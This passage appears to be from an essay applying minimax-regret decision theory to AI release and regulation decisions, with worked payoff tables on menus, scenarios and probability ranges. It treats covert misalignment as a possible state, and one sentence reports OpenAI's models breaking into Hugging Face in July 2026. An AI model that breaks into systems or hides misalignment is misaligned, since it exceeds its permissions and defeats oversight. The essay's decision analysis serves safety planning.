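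In the running example, an aligned system has an 80% chance of passing the test and a misaligned one has a 10% chance. After a pass, alignment has a weight of 1 and misalignment has a weight of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The weighted regret is then 50 for releasing and 100 for withholding, so the company releases the system. After a failure, misalignment has a weight of 1 and alignment has a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The weighted regret is then 400 for releasing and about 22 for withholding, so the company withholds it.

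With these starting weights, the company makes the same choice as someone who begins with even odds and updates them in the ordinary way. The method gives the company a reason to act on the test, but it does not address the objection that minimax regret treats the probability of misalignment as 50%.

### Options the company has given up

Waiting can cause a reversal even when nobody learns anything, because some options become unavailable while the company waits. Halpern and Leung ask whether those lost options should still count when the company calculates its regret.

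Suppose that releasing a system now would bring 100 units of benefit if it is aligned, while releasing it in six months would bring 80. Releasing it at either time would cause a loss of 90 if it is misaligned. At the start, both release plans have a maximum regret of 90, and never releasing has a maximum regret of 100. The company breaks the tie by planning to release later, so that its customers have time to prepare. Over the next six months, it learns nothing about whether the system is aligned.

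| Option after six months | Payoff, aligned | Payoff, misaligned | Largest regret, early release left out | Largest regret, early release counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release late | 80 | −90 | 90 | 90 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

If the company compares only the options it still has, it withholds the system and abandons its plan. If it also counts early release, which it can no longer choose, withholding an aligned system falls 100 short of the best it could have achieved, so it releases the system as planned.

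A company that left out lost options but foresaw this reversal would know that waiting would end in withholding. At the start, it would therefore be choosing between releasing now, with a largest regret of 90, and never releasing, with a largest regret of 100, so it would release now.

Halpern and Leung illustrate the problem with a student who has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. She enjoys playing more than studying, but if the exam is hard, she does very well if she studies on both days and badly if she never studies. The payoffs below are examples that satisfy Halpern and Leung's conditions.

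| Plan | Payoff, hard exam | Payoff, easy exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two, lost plan left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 12 | 0 | 10 | No longer possible |
| Play, then study | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Play both days | 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

On the first day, she decides to play and then study. On the second, if she compares only the two plans that remain, she plays again. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination. If her comparison still includes the plan of studying both days, the regrets remain 6 and 8, and she studies as she intended.

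They prove that such reversals cannot occur if the decision maker keeps comparing the options with the original menu and learns nothing new. Each plan's regret then stays the same, so the best plan remains the best after others become impossible. If the decision maker learns something, keeping the original menu is still necessary to rule out reversals in general, but it is not sufficient. In a version of the exam example with weighted probabilities, the student plans to play and then study. On the second day she finds out whether the exam is hard or easy, and she prefers to play either way. People who maximise expected utility do not reverse their plans like this.

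There is also a case for dropping lost options. Some decision theorists hold that only what a person can still achieve should matter. If lost options count, two companies with identical systems and options today may decide differently because one missed an earlier release date. That difference is hard to justify to anyone the system might harm. Dropping lost options also simplifies the calculation.

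In the release example, the dispute matters only because the possible loss of 90 lies between the late benefit of 80 and the early benefit of 100. If the loss were 400, the company would withhold under either approach. Where the two approaches lead to different decisions, the company could at least let customers know which one it will follow by committing publicly at the start.

### Limits that change with the evidence

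A regulator has a further difficulty because the developer usually learns about a system first. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, a regulator and a developer start with the same probability that a technology is harmful. The developer can learn more as it scales the technology up, but the regulator cannot see what it learns and does not know how quickly it will learn, if at all. The regulator does know that the developer would scale up further than society would want on the same evidence.

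In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator seeks the highest expected payoff she can guarantee however the developer learns. She is maximizing her worst-case payoff, as in maximin, rather than minimizing regret. She also assigns a probability to harm, so the only ambiguity is about what the developer might learn.

The best policy under this criterion is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on scale. Below the limit, the developer pays no extra tax for further development, so the fee does not distort its response to new information. If the developer becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop as well. At the limit, the developer must stop whatever it has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test new products within set boundaries. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox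 for financial technology.

Without a hard limit, the worst case is one where bad news would come suddenly and each step without it makes the developer a little more confident. The developer then remains just confident enough to continue after the regulator, with the same information, would have stopped. In some of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the result for society can be arbitrarily bad. If the regulator also learns over time, she should adjust the limit as her own beliefs change, but the developer's greater confidence is not in itself a reason to raise it.

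Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model adds learning by waiting, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for a while. Using what she knows at each date, the regulator works out how quickly she would expand the technology if she controlled it herself. She then forbids the developer to go beyond that path. The developer may go more slowly, so that it can still stop at a smaller scale if bad news arrives later.

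This adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee even if the regulator does not know how much of the harm the developer ignores. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only time-consistent policy with that guarantee. Under a time-consistent policy, the regulator never reaches a point where a change would be at least as good in every case and better in some. She therefore doesn't need to bind herself in advance, though a company following minimax regret might need to.

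A regulator who used regret might choose differently. Suppose she puts the chance of misalignment at 30% in the running example, and the developer would bear a tenth of the harm. She can ban release or leave the decision to the developer.

| Regulator's choice | Expected payoff to society if the developer has learned nothing | Expected payoff to society if the developer knows the truth | Worst expected payoff | Largest regret |
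|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Let the developer decide | −50 | 70 | −50 | 50 |

A developer that has learned nothing releases the system because it bears little of the harm, while one that knows whether the system is aligned releases it only if it is. A regulator concerned with the worst payoff bans release. A regulator using minimax regret lets the developer decide, because a ban might block a system that the developer knows is aligned. Koh and Sanguanmoo's criterion gives that loss no weight, so their results do not show that a speed limit would minimise regret.

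They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. But in their own model, a run of steps without bad news can also lead a developer to continue for too long, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

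## How an added option can reverse the verdict

Adding an option can change the choice under minimax regret even if nobody chooses the new option. Critics have argued since the early 1950s that this makes the rule irrational, because a rational choice between two options should not depend on a third that nobody chooses.

Suppose a customer in a café prefers tea to coffee, but switches to coffee when the waiter mentions that there is also hot chocolate. She seems confused, because the hot chocolate has no bearing on whether tea is better than coffee. She violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others.

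The statistician Herman Chernoff published the objection in 1954, calling it "very serious" in a passage quoted in Manski's *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008). He felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), which appeared in a book in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor studied more systematically which conditions each decision rule satisfies. Minimax regret fails one called "row adjunction", which requires that adding a row to the payoff table not change the ranking of the existing rows. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that Leonid Hurwicz had taken his axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff before Milnor's work appeared.

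### Two reversals

In the running example, the largest regret is 400 for release and 100 for withholding, so the company withholds. Suppose the company then considers another option, releasing the system without any safeguards. Customers could use everything the system can do, and this option would be worth 450 if the system is aligned, but the loss would be 2,000 if it is misaligned.

| Option | Payoff, aligned | Payoff, misaligned | Regret, aligned | Regret, misaligned | Largest regret |
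|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −400 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Unguarded release | 450 | −2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The company now chooses the ordinary release, although it has learned nothing new about that release, about withholding or about the system's alignment.

The unguarded release adds 350 to the regret of both original options if the system is aligned. The verdict changes because minimax regret compares only the largest regret of each option. Withholding has its largest regret in the aligned state, so its maximum rises from 100 to 450. Ordinary release has its largest regret in the misaligned state, where the new option makes no difference, so its maximum stays at 400. If the company compared expected regrets instead, both would rise by the same amount and it would not switch.

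An added option can also change the verdict from release to withholding. Suppose a less dangerous system gains 100 if aligned and loses 80 if misaligned. If the only options are release and withholding, a company using minimax regret releases it. A third option is an emergency programme, in which the company withholds the system and spends heavily on defences against misaligned AI. The programme loses 50 if the system is aligned and gains 30 if it is misaligned.

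| Option | Payoff, aligned | Payoff, misaligned | Regret, aligned | Regret, misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −80 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Emergency programme | −50 | 30 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The company rejects the programme but now withholds the system.

A single condition explains both reversals. Let G be the best payoff that any option on the menu offers if the system is aligned, and let H be the best if it is misaligned. As long as G is at least as large as H, release has a smaller largest regret than withholding only when

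G > H + L.

When release and withholding are the only options, G equals B and H is 0, so minimax regret favours release only if B is greater than L. Adding the unguarded release raises G to 450, which is more than 400, so the verdict changes to release. Adding the emergency programme raises H to 30, and 100 is less than 30 + 80, so the verdict changes to withholding.

Once another option sets G, the condition no longer includes the benefit of ordinary release. Suppose that benefit were only 1 unit instead of 100. With the unguarded release available, the largest regret would be 449 for ordinary release, compared with 450 for withholding. Minimax regret would therefore choose ordinary release, even though the company would risk losing 400 units to gain 1.

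Partial release does not avoid the problem. In the running example, adding the unguarded release as an option raises the best share of customers from 20% to 90%. The regrets of releasing to a share d are then 450 − 100d and 400d, which are equal at 90%. The company would still give the unguarded version to nobody, even if it could offer that version to only a few customers. For the less dangerous system, adding the emergency programme reduces the best share from 56% to 39%.

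### Choosing in a circle

Minimax regret can also rank options in a circle when a company compares them two at a time. Suppose a system may be aligned, repairably flawed or covertly misaligned, and the company can release it, release it in stages or withhold it. A staged release is expensive and is worthwhile only if early users find a flaw that developers can repair.

| Option | Aligned | Repairably flawed | Covertly misaligned |
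|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Staged release | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Withhold | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the company has only two options, the largest regret of each is the most by which the other beats it in any state. Under minimax regret, the company therefore chooses the option whose largest advantage over the other is greater.

| Comparison | Winner | Winner's best advantage | Loser's best advantage |
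|---|---|---|---|
| Release and staged release | Release | 2, if aligned | 1 |
| Staged release and withholding | Staged release | 2, if repairably flawed | 1 |
| Withholding and release | Withhold | 2, if covertly misaligned | 1 |

If a board compares two of the options and then compares the winner with the third, the option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three win. If the board compares all three together, each has a largest regret of 2, so the circular ranking disappears but the three options tie.

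A circle needs at least three states. With two states, the option with the larger total payoff wins any direct comparison, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. With three states, the best advantages can fall in different states, as they do here, and the option with the larger total can lose.

A reversal can still occur with only two states. In the running example, withholding has a total of 0, ordinary release has −300 and unguarded release has −1,550. Withholding therefore beats each of the others in a direct comparison, but it loses to ordinary release when all three options are available.

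Philosophers often argue against circular preferences with a story about a "money pump". A trader gives someone an apple, then charges her a penny to exchange it for an orange, another to exchange the orange for a fig, and another to exchange the fig for the original apple. If she prefers each new fruit to the last, the trader can repeat this until she has no money left. Manski replies that she loses her money because she forgets past trades and ignores future ones. If she knew all three trades were coming, she could treat them as a single decision.

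He also gives a case where circular choices make sense. A farmer has three fields. He can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Corn earns 2 in one state and loses 1 in the other, and soy does the reverse. If he plants corn in the first field, soy in the second, and nothing in the third, he seems to prefer corn to soy, soy to nothing, and nothing to corn. But he earns 1 in either state, and no plan has a better worst case or a smaller maximum regret. This works because he makes all three choices and the crops offset each other. A company deciding about one system carries out only one option, so it has no similar reason to choose in a circle.

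### Options that make no difference

An added option changes the regrets of the existing options only if its payoff is higher than all of theirs in at least one state. Many added options leave the best payoff in every state unchanged, so they can affect the verdict only if the company chooses them.

Releasing the system to 20% of customers, for example, has a payoff of 20 if the system is aligned and −80 if it is misaligned. Full release is still the best option if the system is aligned, and withholding is still the best if it is misaligned, so adding the 20% release leaves the largest regret at 400 for full release and 100 for withholding. The decision changes only because the company chooses the 20% release.

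Minimax regret avoids a common human bias called the decoy effect. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers offered 106 people $6 or a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When the researchers offered 115 other people the same choice plus an unattractive pen, 2% took the unattractive pen, but 46% took the good one. Someone using minimax regret would ignore the unattractive pen because the good pen is better in every state.

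The unguarded release and the emergency programme are different because each is the best option in one state, so a defender of minimax regret might say that they are not irrelevant. If the system is aligned, the world could have had 450 units of benefit. But it misses 350 of those units whether the company chooses ordinary release or withholds, so missing them is no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

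### Who writes the menu

If an unchosen option can affect the verdict, people have a reason to propose options they do not want chosen. Anderson and Zachary are particularly concerned about planners who select from projects that different firms propose. In one of their examples, a planner using minimax regret selects only Y when projects X, Y and Z are all proposed, but selects both X and Y when nobody proposes Z. A competitor of the firm behind X could therefore block X by proposing Z, even though Z would not go ahead either.

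If an option is the sole best choice in some scenario, someone can provably always make it win by adding another option. The added option has to do extremely well in that scenario and badly in the others. In the running example, release is best if the system is aligned and withholding is best if it is misaligned, so anyone who can add whatever option they like can obtain either verdict.

In an AI company, the menu might come from the product team, the safety team or the executives. A product team that wanted an ordinary release could propose an unguarded one, and a safety team that wanted to withhold the system could propose an emergency programme. Each team would only have to persuade the others that its proposal was possible and would do well in one state, not that it was a good idea. Nobody would test that claim, because the company would not carry out the proposal. In the running example,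 adding an unguarded release reverses the verdict if that release is worth 401 when the system is aligned, but not if it is worth 399.

An outside regulator could set the menu of options instead. The company could then no longer add decoys, but it would probably still supply the estimates of what each option would achieve, and the verdict would still depend on options that nobody intended to use.

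The verdict can also depend on whether decisions are made separately or together. Anderson and Zachary give an example where a planner would approve either of two identical projects when considering it alone, but only one when considering them together. Suppose a company has two AI systems, each worth 100 if aligned and −80 if misaligned, and knows that they are either both aligned or both misaligned. If the systems are judged separately, each should be released. If they are judged together, the largest regret is 160 for releasing both, 200 for releasing neither, and 100 for releasing one, so only one should be released. Someone who wanted to stop one of the releases could therefore do so by having the two decided together.

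To make manipulation harder, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median payoff in each state instead of the best, which gives extreme payoffs less influence. On a short menu, however, this can make manipulation easier. In the running example, the company would still withhold with only the two original options. Adding a botched release worth 50 if the system is aligned and −2,000 if it is misaligned has no effect under minimax regret, because ordinary release is better in both states. But it changes the median payoffs to 50 and −400. Ordinary release never falls below them, while withholding falls 50 below the median if the system is aligned, so the company would switch to ordinary release. The median is likely to work better on a long menu, where a single addition usually moves it less.

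### Putting everything feasible on the menu

One reply to the objection is that the menu should contain everything the company could do, so that nobody can add a feasible option or leave one out.

Requiring the menu to include every feasible option would prevent some manipulation, but people would still disagree about what is feasible. When OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, it could presumably have offered them to everyone. The regret of the restricted release would then have to include any benefit that the unrestricted one would have brought if the system was aligned. The company might also be able to destroy the system, sell it to a single government, or publish it for anyone to copy.

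A complete menu would also make the calculation depend on the most extreme options. G would be the payoff from the option that does the most good if the system is aligned, which could be a very permissive release. H would be the payoff from the option that does best if the system is misaligned, which could be a drastic response. The company may find these payoffs the hardest to estimate, whereas in the simple case it only had to decide whether B or L was larger.

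The company could instead leave out any option that no responsible developer would choose. The unguarded release would be an obvious candidate, since it risks losing about 4.4 units for every unit it might gain. But the ordinary release is hardly better, since it risks losing 4. If the company judges one of them too reckless, it has nearly ruled out the other before calculating any regrets.

A more mechanical approach avoids both reversals by removing the option with the largest maximum regret, recalculating and repeating until one option remains. In the running example, the company removes the unguarded release first and ends up withholding. With the less dangerous system, it removes the emergency programme first and ends up releasing.

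With two states, though, this procedure always ends with the option whose payoffs have the highest total, or one of them if several tie. Each eliminated option has a lower total than the option that beats it in the state where it does worst, so an option with the highest total can't be eliminated until every option with a lower total is gone. The company would be choosing by expected value at even odds, and so relying on a probability after all.

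A company that does use minimax regret can at least repeat the calculation, leaving out the options it would not choose one at a time. If the verdict changes, the board will know that it depends on the payoffs of an option nobody intends to take, and can ask who proposed that option.

### When menus do matter

The requirement that Chernoff defended is often called Sen's α, after the economist Amartya Sen, but in 1993 Sen gave examples of sensible people who violate it because their choices depend on what else is available. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. Someone else might politely leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two.

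These examples show that the requirement has exceptions. But in both, the added option changes what the original choice means or what the person knows about it. Tea with a drug user may be different from tea with an ordinary acquaintance, and taking the last apple deprives someone else of it.

Something similar can happen in a release decision. If engineers report that an unguarded version would be worth 450, the company may learn that the system is more capable than it thought. It should then reconsider what an ordinary release would do, including how much harm it could cause. But in the reversals above, the payoffs of release and withholding stay the same, so Sen's examples do not explain why the company should change its choice.

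A closer parallel is a decision maker who must answer to critics. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) suggests that Savage's rule suits elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. If the public compares the result with the best that any option could have achieved, an unchosen option can increase the blame. That may explain why someone who wants to avoid criticism would use minimax regret. It is a weaker reason for a company to use the rule when other people would suffer the harm, because making the company's decision easier to defend does not help them.

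### Weaker requirements

Another reply is that the full requirement is too strong and should be replaced with one that minimax regret satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, use the condition that a new option should not affect the ranking of the others if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. They prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several others, including that relabelling the options or states should make no difference.

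Their proof assumes that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every outcome with an aligned system were better than every outcome with a misaligned one, the same conditions would also allow a rule that ignored one of the two states.

In 2008, the economist Takashi Hayashi published axioms that allow only rules based on regret. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) brings several such systems into one framework. According to Anderson and Zachary, it gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. Two are limited versions of independence. One covers cases where no option's payoff depends on the state, and the other covers new options that never beat all the existing ones. Neither rules out the reversals above, because in each reversal some payoffs depend on the state and the added option is best in one state.

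Stoye also uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity from a person's behaviour. If her choice between two options changes when other options are added or removed, she is acting as someone without settled probabilities would. Anderson and Zachary explain the connection with a related result about rules that combine an option's regrets into a single score. The score changes smoothly with the regrets and never improves when one of them rises. If there are at least three options and the ranking of any two never depends on the payoffs of another, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities.

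The unguarded release shows why, because it added 350 to the regret of both original options in the aligned state. For independence to hold, such equal additions must never change which option has the lower score. Only a weighted sum of the regrets has this property in general, and if the weights add up to 1, they work as probabilities. A company that wants to use regret without the result depending on which other options are available therefore has to assign probabilities, which it was trying to avoid.

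The other main rules that treat all states alike fail in different ways. The table compares them on three requirements that many people find reasonable.

| Rule | Unaffected by unchosen options | Unaffected by a loss that every option shares in one state | Unaffected by splitting one state into two identical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
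| Expected value with all states equally likely | Yes | Yes | No |

Hansson's dying lake was an example of maximin failing. Puppe and Schlag's results imply that no rule can pass all three tests and also meet their basic conditions, which include treating the states alike. Chernoff's own requirements led him to treat all states as equally likely. He disliked this conclusion and delayed publishing it for several years, hoping the issue would be resolved in time.

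*A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight desirable properties and notes that no commonly used decision rule has all of them. An iterated version of minimax regret has all eight in problems that meet certain conditions, and Nordbrock gives examples to show that these conditions are necessary.

These results weaken the claim that minimax regret is uniquely irrational, since a critic who has no probabilities must also give something up. They do not show that accepting dependence on the menu is the right choice. Someone who finds the reversals absurd can reject the weaker axioms for allowing them. A company with a credible probability of misalignment doesn't face this problem, because expected value passes all three tests. If the company splits a state into two, it can divide that state's probability between them.

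### Manski's reply to Chernoff

Manski rejects the demand for independence. Under his principle of "respect for actuality", advice should help a person do well in the decision she actually faces, and what she would have chosen from another menu is hypothetical. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the crops available to him, and it would not help him to know that his choice was consistent with one he would have made from a different list.

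Manski observes that Chernoff consulted only his own intuition and "did not argue that minimax-regret decisions have adverse welfare consequences." This criticism is fair, because in the first reversal the company makes a single choice, and its payoff does not depend on what it would have chosen from another menu.

But the reply also supports many other rules. Manski thinks that, without probabilities, the only requirement everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options. Neither release nor withholding dominates the other in either reversal, so he would call both choices rational. He presents minimax regret as one reasonable way to choose between them and does not claim that a company must use it.

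Manski also assumes that the decision maker knows what her options are, but in a release decision the options themselves may be in dispute. If minimax regret favors withholding the system on the safety team's menu and releasing it on the product team's, respect for actuality does not determine which menu the company should use.

*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives a more positive case for the rule. Manski describes an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best achievable result, and writes: "A decision with small maximum regret is uniformly near optimal across all states." Such a decision is attractive when one exists. In the running example, withholding is never more than 100 units from the best result on the original menu.

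When the unguarded release is an option, no option is close to the best in both states. Ordinary release can fall 400 units short, and withholding can fall 450 short. The 450 is correct if the unguarded release is a real possibility, because the world would lose that much if the company withheld an aligned system. But the company has already rejected the unguarded release, and ordinary release can still do at most 100 units better than withholding and as much as 400 units worse.

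## Which scenarios and probabilities are counted

A company that uses minimax regret doesn't have to estimate how likely each state is, but it must decide which states to count. That choice can determine whether the company releases or withholds the system, because it judges each option only by its largest regret across those states.

Suppose the company lists five states instead of two.

| State | Payoff of release | Regret of release | Regret of withholding |
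|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Aligned but unreliable | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Slightly misaligned | −30 | 30 | 0 |
| Seriously misaligned | −150 | 150 | 0 |
| Dangerously misaligned | −400 | 400 | 0 |

The largest regrets are still 400 for release and 100 for withholding, so the company withholds. It could delete the three middle rows, or give them any payoffs between −400 and 100, without changing the answer. If it could release to only some of its customers, the best share would still be 20%.

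Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If a planner must choose n quantities, each of which can take any value within a range, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many are on the full list. The share of customers who get the system is one such quantity, so two scenarios are enough. If the company also had to choose how much to spend on monitoring, three would be enough.

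At the best share, releasing to more customers would increase regret in the misaligned state, and releasing to fewer would increase it in the aligned state. In the same way, two stops hold a bead in place on a wire, and three pegs can hold a coin in place on a table. The theorem requires that the planner can choose any mixture of two permitted choices, that the mixture's regret in any scenario is never larger than that of the worse choice in that scenario, and that every selection of scenarios has a single best choice.

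The result for decisions that can be adjusted by degrees does not cover yes-or-no decisions, since a planner cannot half approve a project. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner decides which of three projects to approve, and removing any one of five scenarios changes the decision. But a choice among k options depends on at most k scenarios, one to set the largest regret of each option, so two are enough for a choice between release and withholding.

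A long list of scenarios can make an analysis look more thorough than it is. A 2015 report on Britain's electricity supply considered 19 scenarios, but Anderson and Zachary found that just two of them determined the minimax-regret answer of 47.8 gigawatts of generating capacity. They warn that planners who adopt minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

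### Adding one remote state

Suppose an engineer suggests that the system, if aligned, might help cure most cancers, a gain of 1,000 units. A colleague replies that a misaligned system might start a war, a loss of 5,000 units.

| States counted | Largest regret, release | Largest regret, withhold | Verdict | Best share if the company can split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and misaligned | 400 | 100 | Withhold | 20% |
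| Cancer cures added | 400 | 1,000 | Release | 71% |
| Cancer cures and war added | 5,000 | 1,000 | Withhold | 17% |

Each suggestion reverses the verdict, and neither person has to say how likely the new state is. If the engineer's new state is very unlikely, it barely changes the expected value of release. With a 30% chance of misalignment, that value is −50, and adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of the cancer cures raises it only to about −49.

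A company using maximin would ignore any cures the AI system might make possible, but an extreme harm could still determine its choice. Under minimax regret, an extreme benefit could determine the choice too.

The reversals in the previous section came from options that nobody intended to take, but an added state is harder to dismiss. If the cancer cures are possible, withholding might deprive the world of 1,000 units, and the company should take that into account. The objection is that minimax regret treats a far-fetched state the same as a likely one.

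### Splitting a state

Splitting a state into several with the same payoffs does not change which option minimax regret selects, but it can change the choice under a rule that gives every state equal probability. Suppose the company divides the aligned state into five, according to whether customers would use the system mainly for medicine, teaching, law, engineering or entertainment. In all five, release is worth 100 and withholding is worth 0. The largest regrets stay at 400 and 100, because the new states only repeat the regrets of the original one.

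A company that gave every state equal probability would change its decision if it listed six states instead of two. With two states, misalignment has a probability of one half and release has an expected value of −150. With six, misalignment has a probability of one sixth and release has an expected value of about 17, so the company releases the system even though it has learned nothing about alignment. This is a good reason to prefer minimax regret to the principle of insufficient reason, although the two rules agree when there are only two options and two states.

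But this advantage applies only to exact copies. Suppose an aligned system has a 90% chance of bringing 50 units and a 10% chance of bringing 550, so the benefit of 100 is an average. If the company counts these outcomes as separate states, the largest regret of withholding rises to 550 and the company releases. If it averages them first, it withholds. Averaging seems better when the company has credible odds, because otherwise it ignores something it knows. But it would then have to explain why those odds are credible when the odds of misalignment are not.

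### Deciding which states to admit

One way to handle far-fetched states is to leave them out. Gardiner's version of maximin applies only when threats are realistic, and a company could similarly ignore any state with a probability below one in a thousand.

To apply that threshold, the company needs at least rough probabilities, which it was trying to do without. A small change in probability can also reverse the decision. At a probability of 0.11%, the cancer cures would count in full and the company would release the system, while at 0.09% they would not count at all and it would withhold the system. The threshold also removes an advantage of the rule, which is that splitting one state into several copies doesn't change the result. A 1% chance of disaster would count as a single state, but if the company listed 20 equally likely ways for the disaster to happen, each would have a probability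 of 0.05% and all 20 would be excluded.

Decision theory offers little help in judging which scenarios, or states, are realistic enough to include. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, concede that their earlier advice to use a "realistic" set of states was too loose. Leaving out states that belong in the set will make some options wrongly look dominated, and including states that don't belong will make some dominated options look acceptable.

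One proposal gives each state a degree of membership from 0, for impossible, to 1. The company multiplies each regret by its state's degree, then finds the largest result for each option. If the two original states have a degree of 1 and the cancer cures have a degree of 0.3, the largest weighted regret is 300 for withholding and 400 for release, so the company withholds. It would release if the cures had a degree above 0.4.

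Dominitz and Manski distinguish these degrees from probabilities. A probability describes how likely a state is if the list is complete, while a degree of membership reflects doubt about whether the state belongs on the list. The degrees need not add up to 1, so the company can take one state more seriously without taking another less seriously. If the rule already chooses an option that is best in some state, it will still choose an option that is best in that state after the state's degree is raised. Maximin does not adapt as well to these degrees because, if every payoff is positive, multiplying by zero turns an impossible state into the worst one.

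In the basic release decision, however, degrees of membership have much the same effect as probabilities. If alignment has a degree of 1, the company releases when misalignment has a degree below 0.25, because 400 × 0.25 is 100. The ratio of misalignment to alignment is also 0.25 at the break-even probabilities, which are 20% for misalignment and 80% for alignment. A company that cannot defend a probability may find it no easier to defend a degree of membership.

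The true state may also be missing from the list. Dominitz and Manski describe a 2005 study in which the economists Cogley and Sargent modelled the US Federal Reserve as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of the theories in 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%. An AI company may likewise be unable to list a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

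For such cases, Dominitz and Manski add a "none of the above" state and assume limits on how good or bad the options could be in it. Suppose the company assumes that, in any situation it has overlooked, release would be at most 900 units better than withholding and at most 600 worse. If it gives this state a degree of 0.5, the weighted regrets there are 450 for withholding and 300 for release. The largest regret is now 450 for withholding and still 400 for release, so the company releases the system, relying on limits it assumed for a state it cannot describe.

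Anderson and Zachary suggest limiting the influence of extreme scenarios by comparing their probabilities with those of more ordinary ones. The planner chooses a few core scenarios, attaches extreme ones to each, and assumes that each extreme scenario is less likely than its core. The rule then considers every set of probabilities that fits these assumptions and finds each option's largest average regret. If the cancer cures are at most a tenth as likely as ordinary alignment, the largest average regret of withholding is

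(10 × 100 + 1 × 1,000) / 11 ≈ 182,

and the company withholds. It would not be enough to assume only that the cures are no more likely than ordinary alignment, because the average could then reach 550. This approach needs some judgments about probability, but the company may find it easier to compare two scenarios than to give a number to either.

### When the probability has known limits

A company may be unable to give a single probability of misalignment but still be confident that it lies within a range, such as 5% to 30%. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. For each probability in the range, the company compares the expected value of each option with that of the better option.

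| Probability of misalignment | Expected value of release | Regret of release | Regret of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 17.5% | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −50 | 50 | 0 |

The largest regret is 50 for release and 75 for withholding, so the company releases. Under complete ignorance, it withheld.

With two options, the rule acts on the midpoint of the range. Let p* be the break-even probability, B/(B + L). The expected value of release is then

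(B + L) × (p* − p),

so the cost of choosing the wrong option grows in proportion to the distance between the true probability and p*. Release does worst at the top of the range, where its regret is (B + L)(p_max − p*). Withholding does worst at the bottom, where its regret is (B + L)(p* − p_min). *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) uses the same two distances in its analysis of medical treatment. Release has the smaller of the two regrets when

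(p_min + p_max) / 2 < p*.

In the example, the midpoint is 17.5%, which is below 20%. Under complete ignorance, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the midpoint is 50%. These are the same even odds that the rule matched in the basic calculation.

Doctors face decisions with the same structure. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites a guideline that recommends considering a drug when a patient's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years exceeds 1.66%. If 1.66% is the break-even point and a doctor knows only that a patient's chance is between 1% and 3%, the midpoint of 2% favours the drug because it is above 1.66%.

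Considering partial release leads to the same result. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), a planner who cannot split a population should choose the option that minimax regret would have assigned to at least half of it. With a probability range of 5% to 30%, releasing to 60% of the population minimizes the largest regret, at 30, so a company that cannot split the population should release to everyone. Under complete ignorance the best share is 20%, so the company should release to nobody.

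The midpoint of a probability range can depend almost entirely on the upper limit. Suppose the release loss is 10,000, so the break-even probability is about 1%, and the company puts the probability of misalignment between 0.01% and 10%. The midpoint is about 5%, so the company withholds the system, and it would still do so if the lower limit were a hundred times smaller. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude might put the middle of that range at about 0.3% and release the system.

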